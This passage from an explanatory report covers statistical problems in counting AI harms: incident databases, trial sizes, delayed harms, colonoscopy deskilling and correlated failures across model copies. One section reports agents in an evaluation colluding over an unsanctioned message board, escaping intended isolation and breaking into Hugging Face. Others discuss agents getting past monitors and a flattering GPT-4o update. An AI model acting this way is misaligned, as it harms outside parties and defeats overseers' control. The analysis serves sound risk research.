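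### One entry can stand for one person or for thousands

Epidemiologists begin a count with a case definition, a rule for deciding what qualifies. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm if a contributor can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred. The OECD monitor counts a harm only if an AI system led to it, directly or indirectly. Neither definition specifies how many people an entry represents.

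In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, six times as many, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, at least 5,000 times as many as in 2024. Six of the 12 entries were about individuals, three described safety tests that had drawn dangerous replies from chatbots, and three were composite narratives. Two of the composite narratives, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas, account for almost the whole increase in cases.

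The OECD monitor had the opposite problem. It contained 77 matching entries for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, three cases remained, with four people harmed. Counting entries would give 12 for one catalogue and 77 for the other, and neither is close to the number of victims.

Counting victims instead of entries helps only if the number of victims is known. By one estimate that Booth cites, xAI's Grok chatbot was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025, or about 160,000 a day. A database could record that as one incident, but nobody could enter the number of women and children pictured. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort incidents by the number of people "harmed or exposed to risk", with thresholds at 1,000 and 1 million. Because this measure combines the two groups, a flaw in a popular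 app that exposes 1 million people and hurts 1 in 100,000 of them reaches the higher threshold with 10 people harmed.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot measure some harms. They recommend population surveys and data from the companies for very common harms, such as sexual deepfakes, and for private ones, such as a distressed person's conversation with a chatbot.

### A small increase spread over many people

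A survey or trial can detect harm without identifying individual victims by comparing people who use a system with people who don't. But when the harm to each person is small, the comparison needs a very large sample.

Suppose 10% of people suffer some bad outcome in a year, such as a spell of depression or an unpaid debt, and that using a certain AI product raises the figure to 10.1%. Among 100 million users, the product causes 100,000 additional cases. To detect an increase of that size, a trial would have to assign people at random to use the product or not. The number needed in each group is roughly

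n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. Here p is 0.1 and d is 0.001, so n is 16 × 0.09 / 0.000001, or about 1.4 million people in each group.

The 16 comes from two conventions. The trial should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the product does nothing, and should detect a real effect 80% of the time. To meet both, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the measured difference. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so solving for n gives a constant of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

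| Rate among users (usual rate 10%) | Additional cases among 100 million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,000,000 | 14,400 |
| 10.5% | 500,000 | 57,600 |
| 10.1% | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10.01% | 10,000 | 144 million |

The required trial size grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. In the last row, the trial would need more people than use the product.

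Smaller trials are easy to misread. If the true rise is 0.1 percentage points, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would have only about a 6% chance of reporting a significant difference, barely above the 5% chance it would have if there were no true difference. Even if it measured no difference, its 95% interval would run from about 0.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Over 100 million users, that is equivalent to anywhere from 830,000 cases prevented to 830,000 caused. A headline that the trial "found no evidence of harm" would be true, but the trial could not rule out hundreds of thousands of additional cases.

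Increases in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. Suppose an outcome affects 10 in 100,000 people each year and a product raises that rate by a tenth. The product would cause 1,000 additional cases a year among 100 million users, but a trial would need about 16 million people in each group to detect the increase.

A company with 100 million users could run an experiment on 2.9 million of them, which is under 3%, and technology firms routinely test new features by giving them to some users and not others. The company can see whether people keep using the product, but it usually has no data on outcomes such as depression or debt, which others record, if anyone does.

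Public records can be large enough, but their size doesn't correct for the lack of random assignment. Suppose lonely people are more likely to use the product, and 10.3% of its users would have had the bad outcome anyway. If 10.4% of users have the outcome, compared with 10% of other people, the difference is 0.4 points, four times the true effect of 0.1. Tens of millions of records would shrink the margin of error but leave this bias in place. An analyst can adjust for loneliness if someone has measured it, but the adjustment would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a point.

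The same arithmetic applies to bias in hiring. If a screening program cuts the share of one group invited to interview from 10% to 9%, an employer with 5,000 applicants from that group turns away about 50 people it would otherwise have interviewed. Detecting the gap reliably takes about 14,400 applicants from each group. The employer could examine its own records carefully and find nothing conclusive, and each of the 50 would have even less evidence.

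### From a false statement to an injury

False information causes harm through a series of steps. A person sees a false statement, believes it, acts on the belief and is hurt as a result. The number of events depends on the step at which the analyst counts:

injuries = people exposed × share who come to believe × share of believers who act × share of those who are hurt

Suppose a chatbot tells 1 million people that a herbal remedy can replace a prescribed drug. If 5% come to believe it, 2% of those stop taking the drug and 10% of those fall ill, there are 1 million exposures, 50,000 false beliefs, 1,000 actions and 100 injuries. Any of the four could appear in a headline as the number of people affected, and the largest is 10,000 times the smallest.

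The databases mix these steps. One entry that Richards and colleagues discuss records a NewsGuard investigation, which found that TikTok's recommendations steered new users towards false claims about the war in Ukraine within an hour of signing up. The investigation measured exposure and did not show that anyone was persuaded. In another entry, scammers allegedly used AI-made pictures to convince a Frenchwoman that she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. Over 18 months she divorced her husband and sent them $850,000. Her case went through all four steps, but it has the same weight as the TikTok test in a tally of incidents.

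Exposure, belief, action and injury each need their own evidence. Platforms can count exposures from their logs. Measuring belief takes a survey with a comparison group, because some people already held the false belief. If 12% of those who saw a claim believe it and 9% of those who didn't see it believe it too, the claim accounts for at most 3 percentage points, and for less if it was shown mainly to people who already agreed with it. Random assignment removes this bias in who sees the claim. An experimenter can show some people the false version and others an accurate one, then ask what they believe immediately and again weeks later. To measure action in the same people, the experimenter can offer them a real choice that the belief ought to affect, such as where to send money. Experiments usually can't measure injury, because no ethics committee would let participants stop taking their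 medicine, for example.

Researchers therefore tend to have good data on early steps and guesses about later ones. Multiplying the estimates together carries their errors into the result. If the shares of people who believe, act and are hurt could each be half or double the estimate, the number of injuries in the example could be anywhere from about 13 to 800.

Some informational harms occur without anyone being deceived. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The girls were humiliated whether or not anyone believed the images were genuine. Such harms can also leave little evidence. The images had passed through private group chats, and police had not recovered any. The case is in the AI Incident Database because parents organised and reporters wrote about it. If the families had kept quiet, the girls would have been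 harmed just as much, but the database would not have counted it.

### A death after a conversation

Uncertainty about cause also makes harms harder to count, even when the event itself is clear. Several families have sued chatbot companies after relatives who confided in a chatbot died by suicide, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the deaths. The AI Incident Database includes such cases because it records alleged harm. That rule is reasonable for a catalogue meant to catch problems early, but it means the number of cases can't be used as a count of deaths that chatbots caused.

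Coincidence alone would produce many suicides shortly after a conversation with a chatbot. If a chatbot had 100 million users who all opened it at least once a week, and they died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 10,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or roughly 190 a week. All of them would have used the chatbot in the seven days before they died, even if it had influenced none of them.

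Chat logs can show what was said as well as when. If a chatbot discouraged someone from telling their family, or supplied details of a method, the case that it contributed to the harm is much stronger than if the person had asked it for help with homework. Even then, it is uncertain what would have happened without the conversation.

Comparing groups of people can also mislead, because distress can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. In an October 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. If people turn to chatbots when they are struggling, heavy users will have worse outcomes even if the chatbots help. Researchers would need to follow people who started with similar levels of distress and see whether those who used chatbots more fared worse, or randomly assign some users a safer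 version of the product and compare the results.

A harmful system can also prevent harm. If a chatbot contributed to 50 suicides and talked 80 other people out of suicide, deaths would fall by 30. Reporters could find some of the 50 but almost none of the 80, because prevented deaths are rarely reported. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis must subtract the harm avoided from the harm caused. The net figure could be used to judge whether the public is better off with the chatbot, but it would not rebut the 50 families' claim that a better product would have spared their relatives.

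When a harm is diffuse, it is almost impossible to establish what caused any single case. In the earlier example, the AI product raised the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to 10.1%. If the product protected nobody, 100 of every 101 users who suffered the outcome would have suffered it anyway, so the chance that the product caused any given case is about 1%. That chance passes 50% only if the product more than doubles the rate. A product could therefore cause 100,000 cases a year without any victim being able to show that it caused theirs.

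Courts decide such questions one plaintiff at a time. McGregor notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. A verdict can establish responsibility in one person's case, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. A settlement, like the one McGregor mentions between the chatbot company Character.AI and a teenager's family, usually ends a case before a court has ruled on the cause.

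### Harms that arrive late

The latency of a crash, the gap between exposure and harm, is a fraction of a second, so dividing this year's crashes by this year's miles gives the right rate. If an AI harm takes two years to appear, this year's cases come from use two years ago, and dividing them by this year's use understates the rate when use is growing fast.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Let r be the true number of harms per unit of use, g the factor by which use grows each year and L the latency in years. If this year's use is E, the use L years ago was E / g^L, and the harms that appear now number r × E / g^L. Dividing them by this year's use gives

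apparent rate = r / g^L

so the calculation understates the risk by a factor of g^L. If use triples every year and the harm takes two years, the factor is 3², or 9.

In the table, a hypothetical AI tool causes 900 harms per million uses, and each harm appears two years after the use that caused it. The tool's use triples twice and then levels off.

| Year | Uses (millions) | Harms that appear | Apparent rate per million uses | True rate per million uses |
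|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 9 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| 4 | 9 | 2,700 | 300 | 900 |
| 5 | 9 | 8,100 | 900 | 900 |

For two years the tool looks harmless. In year 3 its apparent harm rate is one-ninth of the true rate. Growth then stops, and the apparent rate rises ninefold over the next two years. Someone reading the figures in year 5 could easily blame a recent update, although the tool never changed.

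AI use has grown fast enough for delays to distort harm rates. An index of AI use that Trout and colleagues built for insurers rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025, so a harm that takes two years to appear would have looked about 19 times rarer in 2025 than it was. Reporting delays have a similar but smaller effect. Autonomous-vehicle cases take an average of 170 days to enter the AI Incident Database. If use triples each year, that lag alone would lower the apparent rate by a factor of about 1.7.

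Comparisons with people are the most distorted, because the amount of human work usually changes slowly. If g for human work is close to 1, the human rate is roughly right whatever the latency, and the whole error falls on the AI rate. With a ninefold understatement, a system that causes twice as many harms as people do would appear to cause 0.22 times as many.

Real latencies vary from case to case, which makes the understatement smaller than the formula gives. If use tripled each year, and half of the harms appeared at once and half after two years, the records would miss only eight-ninths of the second half, and the understatement would be 1.8-fold instead of ninefold. Early records would then contain mostly the quick harms, which could mislead an analyst about the kind of harm as well as the amount.

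If harms appear L years after use, the obvious correction is to divide this year's harms by the amount of use L years ago. This requires records of past use, which companies may not have kept, and an estimate of L, which nobody has for a new kind of harm until enough time has passed to observe the delay. Even with both, the corrected rate describes the system as it was L years ago. A model that people used in 2024 may have been replaced several times by the time its delayed harms can be counted.

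### Endoscopists who got used to AI

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring an earlier sign of the harm. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspected growths on the live video. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may get worse at spotting growths unaided, and the resulting cancers would appear years later, with nothing to link them to the software. But clinics already record the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

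*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used that rate to study 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres had introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software.

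| Colonoscopies | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. If the software caused the whole fall, about 39 of the 648 patients went home with an adenoma that their doctor would otherwise have found. Nobody could identify those patients, and some of the adenomas would never have become cancer.

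The third row complicates the usual claim that AI helps. In the same months, doctors found adenomas more often with the software (25.3%) than without it (22.4%). But even with the software, they did slightly worse than they had before it was introduced, though both differences are small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the unaided group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

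The study is also small for the effect it reports. By the formula for trials, reliably detecting a 6-point drop takes about 850 colonoscopies in each group, slightly more than the study had. Detecting a 2-point drop would have taken about 7,600. Studies of this size reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect, so the true fall, if there is one, may well be smaller than 6 points. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change within the range of chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which the researchers concede could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

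Other critics pointed to other things that may have changed during the study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. According to the paper, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore not have worked harder overall, but the mix of patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors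 may have changed their habits instead.

A change of habit would still harm patients, but it would be easier to reverse. A later trial gives that reading some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their gain over the first phase disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

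Both results can be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, so they may have been less watchful on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. But their result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the change in odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, and the lower end would mean a fall of about 5 percentage points.

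The evidence that AI erodes clinical skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about that study, Budzyń and two of its co-authors described it as hypothesis-generating and called for randomised trials.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals let unaided skill lapse, so they recommend scheduled practice with the software off and separate audits of results with and without it. An audit of only the AI-assisted colonoscopies in Poland would have recorded a rate of 25.3% and missed the 22.4% rate on days without the software.

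## Failures shared by many copies of the same system

When every copy of an AI system has the same faults, failures can share a cause, so even a complete count of harms and uses can give a misleading rate. A long record of safe use is then much weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

### What a million safe uses are worth

Suppose 1,000 companies each use the same AI system 1,000 times, and none of those million uses causes harm. If the uses were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at 3 per million. But uses within one company resemble each other, because its staff give the system the same kinds of document with the same instructions. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent trials that would carry as much information, allows for this:

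effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the total number of uses, m is the number in each cluster (here, a company), and r is the correlation between any two uses in the same cluster. If uses fail independently, r is 0, and if they always fail together, r is 1. If r is 0.01, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99, so the million uses provide as much information as about 91,000 independent ones. The upper bound rises about elevenfold, to 33 per million.

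For a rare failure, even a correlation of 0.01 means that when one use fails, each other use in the same company has about a 1% chance of failing too. About 10 of the 999 other uses therefore fail with it, and failures arrive in groups of about 11. The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. For m independent uses, this is m times the variance of a single use. Correlation adds r times the single-use variance for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of uses, which multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r.

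| Correlation within a company | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

More use by the same companies adds little to the effective sample size. If each used the system 10,000 times, the total would be ten million uses, but at a correlation of 0.01 the effective sample size would rise only to about 99,000. Adding companies helps more, unless they also share faults with each other. If everyone depends on one model, so that all million uses form one cluster, a correlation of 0.01 leaves an effective sample size of 100.

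The elevenfold rise is approximate because the formula describes how much a count varies, not the exact chance of seeing zero. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustering, the bound rises only about fourfold. An analyst also can't estimate the correlation from a record without failures, so the estimate has to come from another source.

### A defect that shows itself once a century

Suppose that each year an AI system has a 1% chance of meeting a situation that makes all its copies fail together and harm 100,000 people, and that it otherwise causes no harm. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000 a year, but the chance that no one is harmed in ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

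If people doing the same work would harm 2,000 people a year, the system's true rate ratio is 0.5. Ten years of records would never give a ratio close to that.

| Times the defect strikes in ten years | Chance | Average recorded harms per year | Apparent rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Once | 9.1% | 10,000 | 5 |
| Twice or more | 0.4% | 20,000 or more | 10 or more |

The system does cause an average of 1,000 harms a year, but no single decade will match that average. An analyst who looks at one decade will most likely conclude that the system is perfectly safe, or else that it is at least five times as dangerous as people.

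Ten years without a disaster show only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster. Waymo can collect evidence about its crash rate faster by putting more cars on the road, but more use doesn't shorten the 300 years, because this bound depends on the number of years. If new defects come with new versions of the software, the exposure is the number of releases, and a company that has released ten models without a disaster has ten trials.

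### One defect in 3,871 cars

Driverless cars have already had shared failures on a small scale. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving each time and then recalled all 3,871 affected cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 100% of them as having the defect.

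Twelve of those 13 events happened on two days. When a road crew closes a lane, every Waymo that reaches it encounters the same cones while running the same software. The number of independent trials is therefore closer to the number of construction zones than to the number of miles or cars. Waymo's crash comparison wouldn't reveal the problem, since it leaves out freeways and the report describes no collisions.

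Another recall followed a single event. On 20 April, an empty Waymo detected possible floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, again all with the defect. Millions of miles on dry roads had not revealed it. A third report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before its lights had stopped flashing.

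A fault shared by many copies can at least be fixed in all of them with the same update. Waymo began sending out the construction-zone fix on 16 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive itself had it. No employer could retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks and be sure they had all learned the lesson.

### One attack or 700

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

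This attack counts as one event when estimating how often such attacks happen. The agents shared a model and a task and read each other's messages, so they did not join independently. Hugging Face also suffered only one break-in. The count of 700 agents measures how far the attack spread once it had begun.

The choice between counting evaluations and counting agents matters most for the margin of error. Suppose there are 100 evaluations with 1,200 agents each, and the only attack is one that 700 agents join in a single evaluation. The rate per evaluation is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. The rate per agent is 700 in 120,000, or 0.58%. Treating the agents as independent would give an interval from 0.54% to 0.63%, which is too narrow because all 700 cases come from the same attack.

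A useful record would therefore list one event with a size of 700. Insurers already have to address this in their contracts, through an aggregation clause that defines when many losses count as one. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider specifying in AI policies which factors tie losses together.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A customer could try to avoid shared faults by using models from several companies, but that works only if the models go wrong on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models using existing multiple-choice results. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers.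 In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% expected from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak standard, though, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that two strangers might both choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. On their scale, 0 is the shared failure expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how different two models were by checking how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's. Among 38 models, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086. The excess shared failure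 is therefore real but much smaller than the raw agreement suggests, and picking models that differ roughly halves it.

Errors in the tests also inflate the figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes that kind of agreement to a flawed test.

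Even so, polling several models often helps little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) comes close to measuring an effective sample size directly. If the errors of 15 models were independent, averaging their estimates should shrink the error they share by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. On the paper's first set of questions, the factor was 1.00, so the 15 models had an effective sample size of one.

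Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all of them fail together, which is what matters for a disaster. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three miss question 1, and each then misses a different one of the other three. In another, A and B miss question 1, A and C miss question 2, and B and C miss question 3. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, because every pair shares one error. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

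Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 missed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The studies don't all agree. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Some combinations of models may therefore protect against shared errors, but a buyer would have to test them together to find out. All of these studies used set questions, so they measured shared wrong answers in tests rather than shared harms.

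### When every employer uses the same algorithm

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can destroy. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is better than each firm's alternative, because the firms then make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that later work found that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same people.

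Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, so the average applicant got five interviews however the firms ranked people. If the firms ranked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though the average was still five. Some of that 20% were presumably poor applicants whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

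Hedden and Raghavan have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics overstate the danger. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. Even if two firms use the same ranking, the first firm's runner-up can be the second firm's top remaining choice. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs).

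That is a good reply if the harm is unemployment, since the total doesn't change. It is weaker if the harm is being turned away everywhere because of one program's mistake. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect and remove. They accept another objection, that firms sharing one algorithm lose the benefit of several independent opinions. Combining many algorithms into one would restore that benefit, but they doubt firms could do this in practice.

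### Three companies behind most business AI

Insurers worry about shared failures because one cause could trigger claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Trout and colleagues warn that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As an example of a change that reaches everyone at once, they cite a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later.

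The 80% figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from a report on business spending on AI by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Spending is a poor measure of deployments, since an expensive model accounts for a larger share of spending than of use. An earlier edition drew on 150 technical decision-makers and put the three companies' shares of the business market at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% in total, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). The article also notes that Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. That edition left out consumer products, as heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports. The same companies lead in another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, but OpenAI has about 56% of spending. Trout and colleagues themselves list the share of agents that rely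 on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

The surveys agree that a few companies dominate. Market share limits how large a shared failure can be, but doesn't determine how likely it is. Trout and colleagues mention that the risk is lower because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a service goes down, because everyone notices, but not when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers that look right.

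For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large failures of a model provider and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars.

### People share errors too

Human errors aren't independent either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. With three such versions running side by side, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. The versions in the experiment failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

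In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that would also cause people to make mistakes. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

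People also make shared mistakes, and for programmers the cause may be the same. People learn from the same textbooks and follow the same procedures, and a wrong dose in a hospital guideline can harm patients on every ward. A fair comparison requires the effective sample size for both people and AI systems.

It is less certain how much more correlated AI errors are than human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2 three people are worth 2.1. The comparison is rough, partly because the human range comes from other research. Spiro also measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly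 correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

Spiro also found that human forecasters working before ChatGPT existed tended to err in the same subject areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five areas). He concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data.

Clerks and software differ more clearly in the size of their clusters. Suppose each handles a million letters, and the correlation within clusters is 0.01 for both. If clerks share habits within offices that handle 100 letters each, their million letters provide as much information as about 500,000 independent ones. For software, the equivalent number is 91,000 if each cluster contains 1,000 letters, and 100 if every letter depends on one model. Human institutions can also form clusters that large when a whole profession follows one rule, but local habits and individual judgement usually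 break them up.

### Accident frequencies without accidents

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster long before enough disasters had happened to calculate a rate. They express it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. In 1975, when American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

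Engineers get such numbers by breaking an accident into steps. They list the events that could start one, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the probability that each safeguard then fails. Those probabilities come largely from tests and maintenance records of pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to count. Here is a simplified chain with invented numbers:

accident frequency = loss of grid power (0.05 a year) × both backup generators fail × power does not return in time (0.1)

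If each generator fails to start 1% of the time and they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, which gives 5 accidents per 10 million reactor-years. But the generators may share a faulty part because they are the same make, or a flood may reach both because they are in the same basement. If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.01 plus about 0.00009 for independent failures, or 0.00059. Accidents are then about six times more frequent. A third generator of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, because the shared cause would disable it too. In 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors at Fukushima, and three cores melted.

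Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little accident data, partly because inspectors and engineers visited the plants. They want risk modellers to do something similar for AI by writing scenarios to estimate the size of a 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss.

In an equivalent chain for an AI agent, the agent might attempt something harmful, an automatic monitor miss it and a reviewer let it through. If the agent does this in 1 run in 10,000, the monitor misses 5% of cases and the reviewer misses 10% of those, harm occurs in 1 run in 2 million. If the reviewer is instead another copy of the monitor's model and misses 80% of what the monitor missed, the rate is 1 in 250,000, eight times as high. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model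 can fail together on one input while their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues saw a version of this when they used models to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Filling in such a chain would take records of how often agents meet each kind of situation, failure rates for each safeguard under realistic conditions, and tests of the safeguards together, since separate tests can't reveal a shared cause of failure. Nobody outside the AI companies has these figures. Some would soon be out of date, because a company may replace a model after a few months, whereas a nuclear plant can use the same type of pump for decades. It would be easiest to start with safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as spending limits or restricted permissions, because they change less.

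The larger difficulty is listing all the possible accidents. Nuclear engineers can miss one too, but their equipment doesn't search for ways around safeguards, as AI agents can. OpenAI had meant to keep its 1,200 agents apart, so anyone drawing up a chain of events before the July attack would probably have treated them as isolated and left out the message board.

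## Estimating AI harm rates when exposure data are missing

The companies that run AI systems hold most of the data on how people use them. Outside researchers can estimate exposure from public sources or use a method that doesn't require exposure data. Two groups made such estimates in 2026, and both concluded that harm per use is falling. Methods of the second kind have a longer history, in drug safety and road safety.

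### Four labels instead of a rate

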